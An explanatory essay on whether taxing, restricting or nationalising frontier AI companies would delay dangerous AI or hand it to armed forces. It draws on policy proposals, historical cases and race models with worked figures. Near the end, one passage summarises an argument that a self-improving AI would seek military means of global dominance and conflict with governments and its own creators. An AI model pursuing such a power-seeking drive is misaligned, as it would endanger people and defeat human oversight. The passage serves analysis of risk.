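# Whether removing commercial incentives from AI development slows or speeds military AI

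## What the question means

Private companies build most of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and investors fund the work because they expect to profit from it. Some people who fear an AI catastrophe want to remove that profit through taxes, limits on sale or public ownership. They reason that companies race because being first is profitable, and that with less money at stake, developers would slow down and find it easier to agree on safety measures.

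Two objections come up regularly. One is that armed forces would still develop dangerous AI without a profit motive, but a few years later. The other is that banning the research by law would be easier than reducing the profit motive enough to matter.

"Dangerous AI" here means AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe if someone misuses it or people lose control of it. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. The "commercial incentive" is the expected profit that leads firms and investors to fund the development of these systems.

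The objection about armed forces is that dangerous AI would arrive a few years later and belong to a military instead of a company. Either prediction could be true without the other. A state might step in so quickly that there is no delay, or the delay might be long and end with some other kind of organisation in the lead. Someone who accepts both predictions could still favour removing the profit, since many worried people are asking for a few more years to learn how to control such systems. The objection is strong only if the delay is too short to be useful, or if the added harm of a military version would outweigh the benefit of the delay. In its usual short form, the objection also includes no reason to expect "a few years" rather than one or twenty.

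The objection about a ban concerns political difficulty, and it could hold even if armed forces would never build dangerous AI on their own.

### How companies build and pay for frontier AI

Large language models are at the centre of today's frontier systems. They are programs whose behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion of them. In training, computers predict each next fragment of an enormous quantity of text and adjust the parameters when the prediction is wrong. Developers then train the model further on tasks such as writing software, rewarding the attempts that work. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. For a language model, the total is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text.

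All this takes compute, meaning specialised chips, data centres to house them and electricity to run them. It also takes skilled researchers and engineers, a fairly small group whom companies compete to hire. Some of the most important ideas are public. The present wave of language models goes back to a single 2017 paper, according to *Why a research ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The paper described an algorithm that made training practical on specialised hardware already on sale. A defence ministry can read that paper as easily as a company can, but chips, staff and money are harder to get.

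Most of the money for AI development comes from people who hope for a return. *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make 'George Orwell blush'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the American boom as a bargain in which private investors help to finance AI and take on the risk, while private companies initially own the benefits. The risk is considerable, as the security specialist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders explain in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026). Models cost a great deal to train and lose their value within months, when a newer one appears, and Chinese and open-source competitors only a few months behind give similar models away. Even so, Schneier and Sanders write, OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June to sell shares to the public, amid talk of trillion-dollar valuations.

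Investors are paying for expected profits that the companies may never earn. A government can therefore weaken the commercial incentive before there is much profit to tax, because a credible promise to take future profits lowers what investors will put in today.

### Ways of taking the profit out

The mildest version lets companies keep their AI profits up to some high threshold, and the state takes the rest. A harsher version taxes AI profits at 80% or more, either for the companies that develop the models or for every business that uses certain kinds of model. People who favour the harsher tax for safety reasons deliberately exempt non-profit research, because they want to deter investors who seek a return. They would spend part of the revenue on safety research.

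How much such a tax deters investment depends heavily on the rate. Suppose an investor can put $10 billion into a new model, with a one-in-five chance of getting back $100 billion and otherwise getting nothing. The average return is $20 billion, so the bet is attractive. A 20% tax on the winner's $90 billion profit leaves $82 billion, or $16.4 billion on average, and the investor still goes ahead. An 80% tax leaves $28 billion, or $5.6 billion on average, which is less than the $10 billion put in, so the investor doesn't go ahead.

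The treatment of losses matters just as much. In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, the tax lawyer Reuven Avi-Yonah relates the economist Dean Baker's argument that the corporate tax works like a partnership. The government takes a share of the profits and, by letting companies set losses against later tax bills, bears a share of the losses too. If the state in the example reimbursed 80% of a failed investor's $10 billion, the average return would rise back to $12 billion and the bet would be worth making again. A tax designed to slow AI development would have to withhold that relief, which ordinary tax law tends to give.

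A defence ministry that builds a model for its own use earns no profit, so it would owe nothing under a profit tax. Its private contractors would owe tax on their profits unless legislators exempted them, which they could plausibly do in the name of national security. One country's tax also does not apply to developers in another.

Senator Bernie Sanders (not the Nathan Sanders cited above) has introduced a bill that would tax AI companies in shares instead of cash. According to Avi-Yonah's summary, the largest companies would make a one-time transfer of half their equity to a public fund, which Sanders expects to hold $7 trillion. New companies would owe the same when their annual AI sales reached $200 million. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, partly in direct payments to Americans. A tax of this size could deter some projects, because losing half the winnings would leave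 the investor in the invented example exactly at break-even.

But it would also give the government a large holding that gains value when AI companies do well. The legal scholars Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work the bill draws on, see an advantage in giving the Treasury the same interest as other shareholders through a tax paid in stock. That looks more like a drawback to anyone who wants to slow development. Avi-Yonah cares more about control than revenue and would prefer a "golden share", a special holding that gives the government regulatory power over the company. A golden share would let officials restrain a company without limiting what the officials themselves could do.

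Another approach is to make AI harder to sell without limiting profits directly. A regulator such as the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, could require companies to prove that their use of AI meets strict safety criteria. These might cover a model's compute, data and internet access, and the security of its parameters against theft. Strict privacy law could have a similar effect if it made models trained on public data hard to sell. Because such rules apply to commerce, they would not ordinarily cover systems that an army builds or commissions for itself. They could even make the armed forces a more important customer, since a developer whose other markets had closed would have few large sources of revenue besides defence contracts.

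Governments could also tax the training run itself. One formula charges a fee on the product of model size and data:

fee = (parameters × bytes of training data × rate) − allowance, and never less than zero.

A developer who trains an existing model further pays the difference between the tax on the finished model and the tax on the starting model, so developers can't avoid tax by training a large model in many small steps. Leaving aside the allowance, suppose the rate is set so that a model with 175 billion parameters and 45 terabytes of training text costs its developer $1 billion in tax. The rate is then about 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁶ dollars per parameter per byte. At that rate, the tax on a medical program that detects skin cancer, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of images, would be 73 cents. This is close to a tax on FLOP, because the amount of computing also grows with the number of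 parameters multiplied by the number of bytes.

A developer can avoid the tax by renting computers in a country that does not levy it, or try to avoid it by splitting one large model into several smaller ones that work together. A carbon tax makes sense when a thousand drivers do about a thousand times the harm of one, but the first company to reach a new level of AI capability may add far more risk than the next ten that copy it. A levy that rises with how far a model exceeds the current best would fit that risk better, although the current best keeps changing and is disputed.

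Unlike a tax on profit, a tax on training falls on anyone who trains a large model, including non-profit laboratories. In principle it could also fall on a defence ministry, but the government would be moving money between its own accounts and could raise the ministry's budget to match. The tax would constrain a state only if an outside body set and collected it. Some supporters imagine such a body, modelled on the organisation that monitors the ban on chemical weapons, but it would need access to military computing that governments rarely offer.

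Nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership or full control of AI companies or their computing resources, goes furthest in removing private profit. The idea has also moved close to mainstream politics. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Alex Karp, head of the defence software company Palantir, warned fellow executives that supporters of nationalising the leading laboratories had the momentum.

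Schneier and Sanders propose that the United States take over OpenAI and Anthropic if financial markets turn against them. Public bodies resembling the national laboratories would take on research and product development, overseen by Congress. The data centres would operate like electricity or water utilities, with local or regional owners and regulated charges. Executives and investors would not receive generous payouts, and pay would match civil service levels. Schneier and Sanders expect the new agencies to aim at useful AI and stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The public laboratories would ration training according to its cost and public benefit instead of competing to train rival models.

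In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for confiscating AI companies without paying their owners. Ackerman proposes doing this through the Defense Production Act, which gives the US president powers over private industry for the sake of national defence. This is an awkward choice, because part of Ackerman's complaint is that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, and the proposal would use a defence statute to bring them under the government.

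Neither plan's terms bind the state. Public laboratories that ration training today could lift the limits after an election or a security scare, and they would inherit the companies' staff, models and machines. A tax that drives investors away might break up the companies' teams. Nationalisation is meant to keep them together, so it destroys the least capability of all these measures.

A research ban, by contrast, would apply to everyone, including governments. Its advocates want it to cover research into better algorithms because further breakthroughs could make dangerous AI so cheap to build that a ban couldn't be enforced.

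### Three things that "slows or speeds" can mean

"Slowing military AI" can mean that dangerous AI appears later, that armed forces adopt AI more slowly, or that the military does not gain control of the most capable systems. People often shift between these meanings, and evidence about one may tell us little about the others.

The date of dangerous AI is the year when anyone first builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe. That date depends on the fastest developer in the world, so slowing one country's companies delays it only if nobody else is close behind or takes their place.

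Military adoption is the use of AI by armed forces in weapons, intelligence, planning or cyber operations, whoever built it. Harvard's Belfer Center cites an estimate that global military spending on AI doubled to $9.2 billion between 2022 and 2023. This is evidence that armed forces are adopting AI, but not that any of them can build a frontier model. Much adoption also consists of changing how an organisation works. A specialist in military AI told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that the dramatic change from drone swarms would come less from the aircraft than from command and control, the way forces make and pass on decisions. Armed forces using the same model can make such changes at different speeds.

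Whoever owns the most capable AI systems and decides what they do controls the frontier. At present, armed forces can be customers for these systems without owning them. *Some Comments on Recent AI Safety Developments* notes that by August 2025 the US military had signed deals with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the xAI deal alone worth $200 million. Those deals advanced military adoption, but the companies kept ownership of their models. Military-built frontier AI, developed by or for a state's security services under their direction, would be a much larger change.

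A made-up case shows how the three can diverge. Suppose several competing companies in one country are on course to build dangerous AI in five years, and no foreign developer is close to doing so. The government imposes a 90% tax on AI profits with no relief for losses. Investors withdraw and the companies shrink. For a while the armed forces have fewer new products to buy, so adoption slows. In the second year the defence ministry hires many of the idle engineers, buys data centres cheaply and starts a secret programme, which reaches dangerous AI in year eight.

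The tax has delayed dangerous AI by three years. It has also replaced several companies, each with customers, competitors and outside critics, with a single secret programme under military command. That may be a better outcome for someone who mainly fears an accident caused by haste, especially if the ministry uses the time for testing, but it may be worse than no tax at all if the main fear is that a government will use such a system against its enemies or its own citizens. If there is also a strong foreign rival, one year behind and untaxed, dangerous AI arrives in year six. The tax has then delayed it by one year and given the rival the lead.

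## Arguments about what states would do without a profit motive

In the hypothetical case, a defence ministry hired engineers who had lost their jobs because of a tax and bought the data centres cheaply. Most of the outcome followed from that assumption. A real ministry might find that the engineers had moved abroad, or see no reason to spend the money. Cutting private profit could plausibly slow military AI or speed it up, and the argument for either outcome depends on assumptions that people rarely state.

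### How less private money could slow armed forces down

Private investors now pay for much of the research that armed forces later use. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, investors valued it at $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A company can raise money against its valuation, which a ministry can't do, although the valuation itself isn't a research budget.

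One reader's breakdown of *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 forecast by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, gives a rough estimate of how much AI progress depends on money. It measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. About 40% of the growth in effective compute comes from rising spending, 20% from better chips and 40% from better algorithms. If spending stopped rising but chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, progress would fall to 60% of its old pace, and a milestone five years away would be a little over eight years away. A collapse in investment would probably slow progress more, because spending would fall instead of levelling off and because companies also pay for the work on algorithms. These estimates assume that no government makes up the shortfall.

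Chip makers recover their design costs from commercial sales. If a new AI chip costs $1 billion to design and five million are sold, the design adds $200 to the cost of each. A ministry that needed only 50,000 would, as the only buyer, pay $20,000 per chip for the design alone, and it might decide to do without the next generation. But other buyers, such as scientific laboratories or console makers, might keep the designers in business. The effect would also take years to appear. In the first year or two after AI companies stopped buying, chips would be plentiful and cheap, which would help a ministry with cash.

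The number of trained people would shrink slowly. Fewer students would choose machine learning if the jobs disappeared, but the engineers who have already built large models would still know how to build them.

Armed forces also buy finished products. By March 2026, US intelligence officials were using Anthropic's model Claude to interpret material they had collected and to help plan operations, according to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026), a summary of a column by the economist Tyler Cowen. Without commercial models, governments would have to build their own or go without. That would slow military adoption, though perhaps not for some time, since armed forces are still working out how to use the models they have.

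### How it could speed them up, or make the result worse

If AI companies shrank or closed, a state could buy or seize their data centres, but engineers would be harder to acquire. Top researchers command tens of millions of dollars, according to TBPN Digest's account of Cowen's column. Schneier and Sanders would offer the staff of nationalised companies civil service pay and let the dissatisfied leave. Many would leave if researchers work mainly for money.

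There is some evidence that leading AI researchers are not motivated mainly by money. jhallard points out in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that OpenAI attracted such researchers when it was a non-profit offering little prospect of wealth. Senior employees later left to found Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI about safety, though leaving looked like a financial sacrifice at the time. Meta, by contrast, hired researchers from its rivals with packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still has not caught up with the top American laboratories.

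A government could recruit some researchers by appealing to patriotism or safety, but would lose others who object to weapons work. Meta's experience suggests that hiring talented individuals would not be enough to create a working laboratory. The government would do better to take over whole teams, which nationalisation is meant to keep together.

The engineers could also go to another country. Lockwood, in notes on *The National Security Case for Public AI*, observes that if private AI companies are limited only by space, power, cooling and money, several places outside the United States could host them. If the companies moved, the American military would gain little, and the delay would depend on how quickly they could rebuild.

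Another worry is that a state would merge efforts that are now separate. If six companies with equal computing resources were combined into one programme, it could put about six times as much computing into a single model as any of them could alone. The public laboratories that Schneier and Sanders propose would have the machines to train such a model if a later government lifted their limits on training.

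A merger would also let researchers share what they know. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that rival teams would not share insights about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, replied that they would not share insights about making AI more capable either, so secrecy slows both kinds of work and the net effect is unclear. By the same reasoning, a merger could speed up both.

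Merging AI projects probably does not always make a country stronger. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues from the history of earlier technologies that promoting national monopolies does not necessarily make a country competitive. A single programme may choose the wrong method while nobody else tries another. Tom Davidson, a researcher who has written on whether to merge AI projects, thinks two projects are probably better than either one or six. Davidson expects a typical government-led project to bring little improvement, although a well-designed one run by responsible people could be much better.

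Competition among suppliers also gives their staff some power to refuse. In March 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense were in open conflict over the government's use of Claude. When one supplier refuses, a ministry can usually go to another, but switching takes time and the dispute becomes public. Employees of a state laboratory can resign, but they can't withhold a model that the state already owns. This difference affects who controls the most capable systems but has no obvious effect on when they are developed.

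Secrecy would probably grow as well. A company has to release its model to customers, who find faults and publish them. A classified programme would lose most of that outside testing. It would also give foreign rivals less to copy and make it harder for its own researchers to consult colleagues elsewhere. Secrecy could therefore make a military programme more dangerous while slowing it down. People who predict a "faster and worse" outcome often treat speed and danger as a single issue.

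### Whether officials want AI as much as investors do

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Removing the profit motive would directly affect the race among companies. Its effect on the race between the superpowers would depend on what officials want and how much they would spend to get it.

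The journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote a cover story on AI for the socialist magazine Jacobin, summed up the conflict over AI as "capitalism versus humanity", with trillion-dollar companies on one side and civil society groups on the other. One reader agreed that competition makes safety harder but denied that the problem was specific to capitalism. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without capitalism, and invested heavily in space technology, missiles and military aircraft. In 1980 it spent a larger share of its national income on research and development than the United States, Japan or Germany did. It was not noticeably more careful either, as the Chernobyl disaster showed. The reader also cited China, where state priorities drive much of the AI industry and the state directs or supplies part of the investment. The reader thought national plans such as Made in China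 2025 had much more to do with security, control and strategic competition than with free markets.

A second reader thought ownership did matter, because AI progress depends mainly on accumulating computers, and capitalist institutions let people own computers and keep the income from them. A central planner could in theory spend 20% of national income on computing, but the officials making that decision would gain little more from it than anyone else. A private owner who expects huge returns has an obvious reason to buy computers. The second reader mostly saw this as a point in capitalism's favour, but noted that someone who thinks rapid AI progress is bad could see it as a reason to restrain capitalism. The reply was that capitalism probably does advance AI faster, but not by enough to make the economic system the main thing to study or change.

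Lovely accepted that other systems would also feel pressure to build AI, and noted that the philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point in an interview. But Lovely found it telling that the leading laboratories were all corporations. A company can greatly increase its profits by replacing labour with machines, whereas a government has to balance several interests. Advanced AI might bring a government growth and military advantage but reduce stability and popular support. Lovely also called the risk of extinction an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction, and argued that governments are more likely to pay to reduce such a cost, while firms are more likely to pass it on to society. Lovely had also seen claims that the Chinese Communist Party cared less about general AI than about narrow uses such as facial recognition, but had not yet looked into them.

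The Soviet record shows that dangerous technology can be funded without a profit motive. It is weaker evidence of how fast a state would develop general-purpose AI, whose military value is harder to specify in advance than a warhead's. China is a poor test because it has both state direction and profit-seeking companies. Cowen draws nearly the opposite lesson from China because even there, according to TBPN Digest, the private sector built the strongest models.

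Officials can have strong motives other than personal profit, which the argument from ownership leaves out. They gain from larger budgets and promotions, and they fear blame for losing a war. Tomasik quotes Chalmers on a discussion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. Their consensus was that the United States would not prevent the creation of advanced AI even if it saw the danger, because a foreign power would then be more likely to build it first.

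That answer is also a problem for Lovely. A government weighs harm to its own citizens more fully than a company does, but much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on other countries. Officials who believe that a rival will run the risk anyway may conclude that holding back would give up the benefit without avoiding the danger.

Profit and security motives also mix in practice. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* describes how talk of a race with China brings American AI companies government patronage and helps them resist regulation. Companies with less to gain might stop paying for such talk, and officials might then feel less urgency. Some officials would reply that this argument deserves little weight, since rival armies give them enough reason to worry without any company's encouragement.

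### Whether governments would take over anyway

Tomasik expected governments to take control of AI research whatever happened to profits. Tomasik thought the armed forces of powerful countries would not let private research continue indefinitely unless they were very naive. At some point the US military would confiscate the work of a company such as Google or Facebook, if the military was not already secretly ahead. Tomasik conceded that the US government as a whole is slow with computers, but said parts of it were capable, such as the National Security Agency and the military research agency DARPA, and cited the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, as an example of what the country could do when it really tried.

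Tomasik allowed three exceptions. AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react in time, private developers might stay hidden, or they might move to a country where the state could not reach them. The first exception looks more relevant now than it did in 2013. Hashim and colleagues report that some people think AI could train its own more powerful successor without human help as early as the summer of 2027. That would leave a government little time to organise a takeover.

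In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner made the more specific prediction that a race with China would bring the national security state into control of AI research and the main data centres. By 2026 or 2027, officials would be asking whether they needed a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Aschenbrenner presented this as a description of what would happen, "whether we like it or not". An earlier essay, *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, had called AGI effectively the most powerful weapon ever made and proposed a crash programme to make it safe.

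In *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, Maxwell Tabarrok accepts most of those premises but rejects the conclusion. Electricity was also immensely powerful and essential to every tank and missile factory, yet private firms developed most of it and governments became customers. The same holds for steel, computing and many other technologies with military uses. Governments usually keep only the last few steps of production secret. Someone who knows how to generate electricity still can't build a B-2 bomber without the blueprints and the engineers. Tabarrok regards nuclear weapons as an outlier because the state oversees so much of their supply chain.

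Tabarrok's question is therefore whether advanced AI will resemble a bomb or an industrial input. If one system could do any task on command, governments would fight to deny everyone else access to it. If AI is useful in war only when combined with tools, data and specialised knowledge, a government can buy the general model and guard its own applications.

One objection is that AI has a bottleneck that electricity lacks. Training the most capable models may require a $100 billion cluster of chips, which a state could guard much as it guards uranium enrichment plants. Officials may also get what they want without owning the companies, by placing people on their boards, offering help with computer security in return for influence, or restricting who may use a model. They might try these methods first because buying or seizing companies worth trillions of dollars would provoke huge legal and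 political resistance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved between these positions. Tomasik quotes an early prediction by Altman that governments would "out-resource any private company" once they took superhuman AI seriously. According to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*, Altman said in March 2026 that nationalisation did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, but that a close partnership with governments was very important.

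Tabarrok's case is less reassuring than it seems if the profit motive is removed. Governments could simply buy electricity because private companies kept generating it. If a tax closed the companies that supply general AI models, a defence ministry would have nothing to buy and would have to decide whether to produce the models itself. Tomasik and Aschenbrenner predict that governments will take over successful private projects. But seizing a nearly finished system is a much easier decision than paying for years of research before seeing a result, so their predictions are little evidence of what a government would do if private projects never got that far.

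### Whether a state programme would be slow

Cowen's March 2026 column in The Free Press, "How to Lose the AI Arms Race", opened with a warning that America's enemies would not slow down. A summary in TBPN Digest gives his main arguments against nationalising AI. He contrasts the atomic bomb, which the state built through top-down control, with the strongest AI models, which private companies built. He says governments have a poor record of expanding advanced software projects and could not easily match private salaries. He also argues that government procurement rules would destroy the companies responsible for the progress and hand the lead to competitors.

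Cowen ends *The AI arms race* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) by arguing that the biggest risk is that the government with the most powerful AI "becomes the bad guy itself". Cowen cites the Vietnam War as an example of what the United States can do when it acts with too little restraint. Cowen recommends combining fast private development with careful military purchasing and a little anti-war scepticism, but admits that these ideas are not entirely consistent.

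In June 2026, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, argued more fully that state ownership slows innovation. In his account, entrepreneurs try many ideas and discover which ones work, and some of today's leading AI firms were unknown a few years ago. Officials who own or supervise an industry have to choose which firms and methods to support, and they come to protect the firms they already depend on. Thierer cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set American airline routes and fares. Its chairman, Alfred Kahn, found it so attached to the existing airlines that he helped to abolish it. More recently, the Trump administration used the US government's special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

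In these cases, officials accepted some loss of efficiency to protect jobs and established businesses, which supports Lovely's view that governments have more to balance than companies do. The cases are weaker evidence about a crash military programme, because the aviation board was not racing a foreign enemy to build a new kind of aircraft. Companies built today's best models with investors' money available to them, so we cannot infer from their success what a determined state could build if that money disappeared.

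Cowen and Thierer both warn that nationalisation would cripple American AI development, but someone who wants a slowdown could welcome that. Their conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that armed forces would build dangerous AI anyway within a few years, because the American military could hardly replace the companies that quickly. A person can hold both views by expecting another country to build it first, and then the length of the delay depends on how far behind that country is.

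### Rivalry between states and between firms

Tomasik thought that if states did replace companies, agreement might be easier. A race between governments could be preferable to one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. Two governments that deal with each other repeatedly can reward restraint and punish cheating. With more parties, a single defector can spoil the agreement. If each of twelve developers had an independent 90% chance of keeping to a pause, the chance that all twelve would keep to it would be only 28%, compared with 81% for two developers.

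The comparison leaves out that governments have authority over companies. A state can order twelve domestic firms to stop and punish any that refuse, but nobody can do the same to two nuclear powers. Tomasik himself cites the arms control scholar Ted Greenwood, who found no agreement that had stopped a technological change the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. Tomasik also feared that hostile governments would take more risks with safety and might use AI for totalitarian ends. The argument for two states over twelve firms is strongest if the firms are in many countries, or if no government is willing to restrain its own firms.

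In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI*, Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger give a reason to expect military AI regardless of who funds AI development. A rival system or a hostile government could stop an AI system from achieving a very large goal, such as making as many people as possible happy. The system would therefore have reason to acquire the means to defeat them, even if its designers meant well. Turchin and Denkenberger call this a militarisation drive. They define militarisation broadly, as creating instruments that can kill an opponent or change the opponent's will without negotiation, together with a strategy for winning global dominance. They add that a military project which cooperates with people would have an early advantage over civilian ones, and that its AI would improve faster but have distorted values.

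The argument depends on an AI pursuing its own goals on a global scale, and it is strongest when several such systems arrive close together. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that if 1,000 teams succeeded at random times within one year, the typical gap between the first two successes would be about eight hours, though they note that most existing teams were working on narrow AI. With ten teams, the same assumption gives an average gap of about a month. A measure that reduced the number of serious developers could therefore give the first system more time before it faced a rival, even if all the remaining developers were military. That system would still have reasons for conflict with governments and with its own creators.

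### The empirical questions

Much of the disagreement turns on matters that evidence could at least narrow:

- How much of the lost private investment would a state replace, and how soon? The claim of a delay of only "a few years" needs both a willing treasury and a supply of chips that doesn't depend on commercial buyers.
- Where would the researchers go? An intact team that moves into a state laboratory is far more useful to an army than the same people scattered across other industries. A team that moves abroad may help a foreign army instead.
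- Do developers take fewer risks when the commercial prize shrinks but the military prize stays the same?
- Have armed forces built their own systems when suppliers refused them, or have they found other suppliers? If they nearly always find another supplier, we know little about what they would do with none left.
- How far behind is the nearest foreign developer, and would its government slow down too?
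- Do officials who believe that a technology could cause a catastrophe actually delay it when they also believe that a rival is close?

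## What race models predict when the commercial prize is removed

Economists and philosophers use small mathematical models to study whether developers would take fewer risks if only the military prize were left. In a race model, each developer chooses how fast or how carefully to work. Working faster raises its chance of winning, but also the chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone. The "prize" is what the winner gains over the losers, such as market leadership or military advantage. Most of the numbers in these models are assumed, so the models can't forecast dates. They are more useful for showing which assumptions the answer depends on.

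### Hostility and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between zero and one. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

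A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The prize in this model is the difference between a team's own success and a rival's, which equals e and need not involve money.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity between teams, or complete safety if that figure is above one. If μ is 1 and three companies compete with an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is one in three. If two governments replace them and dread each other's victory as much as a disaster (an enmity of 1), the chance rises to one in two. If the governments had the same enmity as the companies, they would take no risk. In this example, replacing three companies with two governments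 makes the race safer only if enmity rises by less than 50%.

The model has no calendar, so it can show how careful the teams are but not when they finish.

### The price of a month's delay

The economist Li Gan (2026) also models the timing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Gan studies a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, each firm divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI systems more capable. Compute doubles every six months. Quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, and better AI systems speed up work on their successors.

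Gan measures danger as a hazard, the chance of a catastrophe per month. A hazard of 1% a month gives about an 11% chance of catastrophe over a year. A powerful model adds some hazard every month it is in use, and each step to a stronger model adds more because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Safety research reduces both. A year of safety research with 5% of compute cuts the hazard at every later stage to a little over a third of what it would have been. Delay therefore gives safety research more time but also prolongs exposure to models that are already dangerous. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra safety research matters more than the longer exposure.

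A firm deciding whether to arrive one month sooner weighs three things:

- It collects its earnings earlier, which is worth the monthly discount rate, r.
- It improves its odds of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N. Here N is the number of racers, π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to earn, and κ is the contest sensitivity, or how strongly an early arrival raises the odds of winning.
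- It adds to the danger, but by only one Nth of what the whole industry would add by speeding up together.

Setting the gains equal to the cost and multiplying by N gives the firm's hurdle. It accepts one more month of delay only if a month's delay by the whole industry would remove at least this much hazard:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan's main case has three firms, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize that makes up half of the industry's final value. The contest sensitivity is 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a firm's odds against a rival by 2.5. The hurdle is about 8.3% a month. Discounting contributes 0.25 percentage points, each firm's neglect of the danger that its speed creates for the others contributes 0.50, and the contest for the prize contributes 7.5.

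Under a rule that sets the same pace for every firm, the hurdle is only 0.25%. Firms deciding jointly take the whole hazard into account, and none loses its chance at the prize when all slow down together.

### What happens when the prize goes

In the model, racing firms put half their compute into making models more capable and get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If arriving early no longer helps a firm win the prize, the contest term drops out and the hurdle falls to 0.75%. Takeoff then lasts 55 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 12%. Abolishing the prize has the same effect in the formula because it sets π to zero. A common rule lengthens takeoff to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe to 6%.

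Removing the contest therefore achieves 91% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would. That share depends on the order in which Gan removes the two causes of haste. If firms first have to count all the danger from their own research while still competing for the prize, the probability of catastrophe falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The two shares average 65%. The 91% figure is the relevant one for a policy that takes away the prize but does nothing about the neglected danger.

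The figure also applies to a very dangerous technology. When Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed, removing the contest first achieves 69% of what a common rule would, and the average of the two orders is 44%. Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, takeoff without the contest would last about 33 months instead of 55. If the probability at full speed is below about 12%, discounting the future and neglecting the danger to others are enough to make firms race at least as fast as in the main case. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% to 10%, although those surveys didn't ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

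In the model, firms know the true hazard. But executives who privately think the hazard is small would have less reason to slow down once the prize was gone, even if they were wrong.

Few of the inputs are measurements. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the size of the prize and the research share, then chose the contest sensitivity that would make three firms race at that share, so the finding that the contest dominates is partly built in. Gan does show that, if the danger is this great and firms still race this hard, impatience and neglect of others' safety cannot alone explain the racing.

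The formula also implies that a seemingly mild tax on profits above a high threshold may reduce the pressure to race more than a harsh tax on all AI profits. Besides the prize, every firm in Gan's model has a basic value that it keeps whether it wins or loses. A tax that took 80% of both would leave π unchanged, so the firms would race just as hard as before unless the tax also reduced the money available for compute, which the model does not cover. A tax above a high threshold would fall mainly on the winner. If it cut the prize by two thirds and left the basic value alone, takeoff would last about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%.

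### Two state projects instead of three firms

Gan's model includes competing laboratories but no governments. The calculations here apply its formulas to a case Gan did not study, in which the commercial race ends and two rival governments take over with one project each.

Suppose first that the military prize is as large as the commercial one and arriving early is just as decisive. With two racers instead of three, the prize makes up 60% of the total value, because there is one fewer basic value to count. The hurdle is 2 × 0.25% plus 7.5% × 1 × 0.60, or 5.0% a month. In Gan's own results for two racers, takeoff comes at 27.7 months, almost ten months later than with three, and the probability of catastrophe is 53%.

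If governments think arriving first matters more in war than in business, the contest sensitivity should be higher. Doubling it means that a one-year lead multiplies a state's odds by six, and the hurdle rises to 9.5%, higher than for the three firms. Both states put 95% of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows, and takeoff lasts 14.6 months. At that pace, Gan's probability of catastrophe is 81%. Under these assumptions, removing the commercial incentive makes the race faster and more dangerous.

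The break-even point is a contest sensitivity about 1.7 times the commercial one, at which a one-year lead multiplies the odds by a little under five. A larger military prize alone can't make up the difference. Even if the winner took everything, the hurdle for two states at the original sensitivity would be 8.0%, slightly below the hurdle for the three firms.

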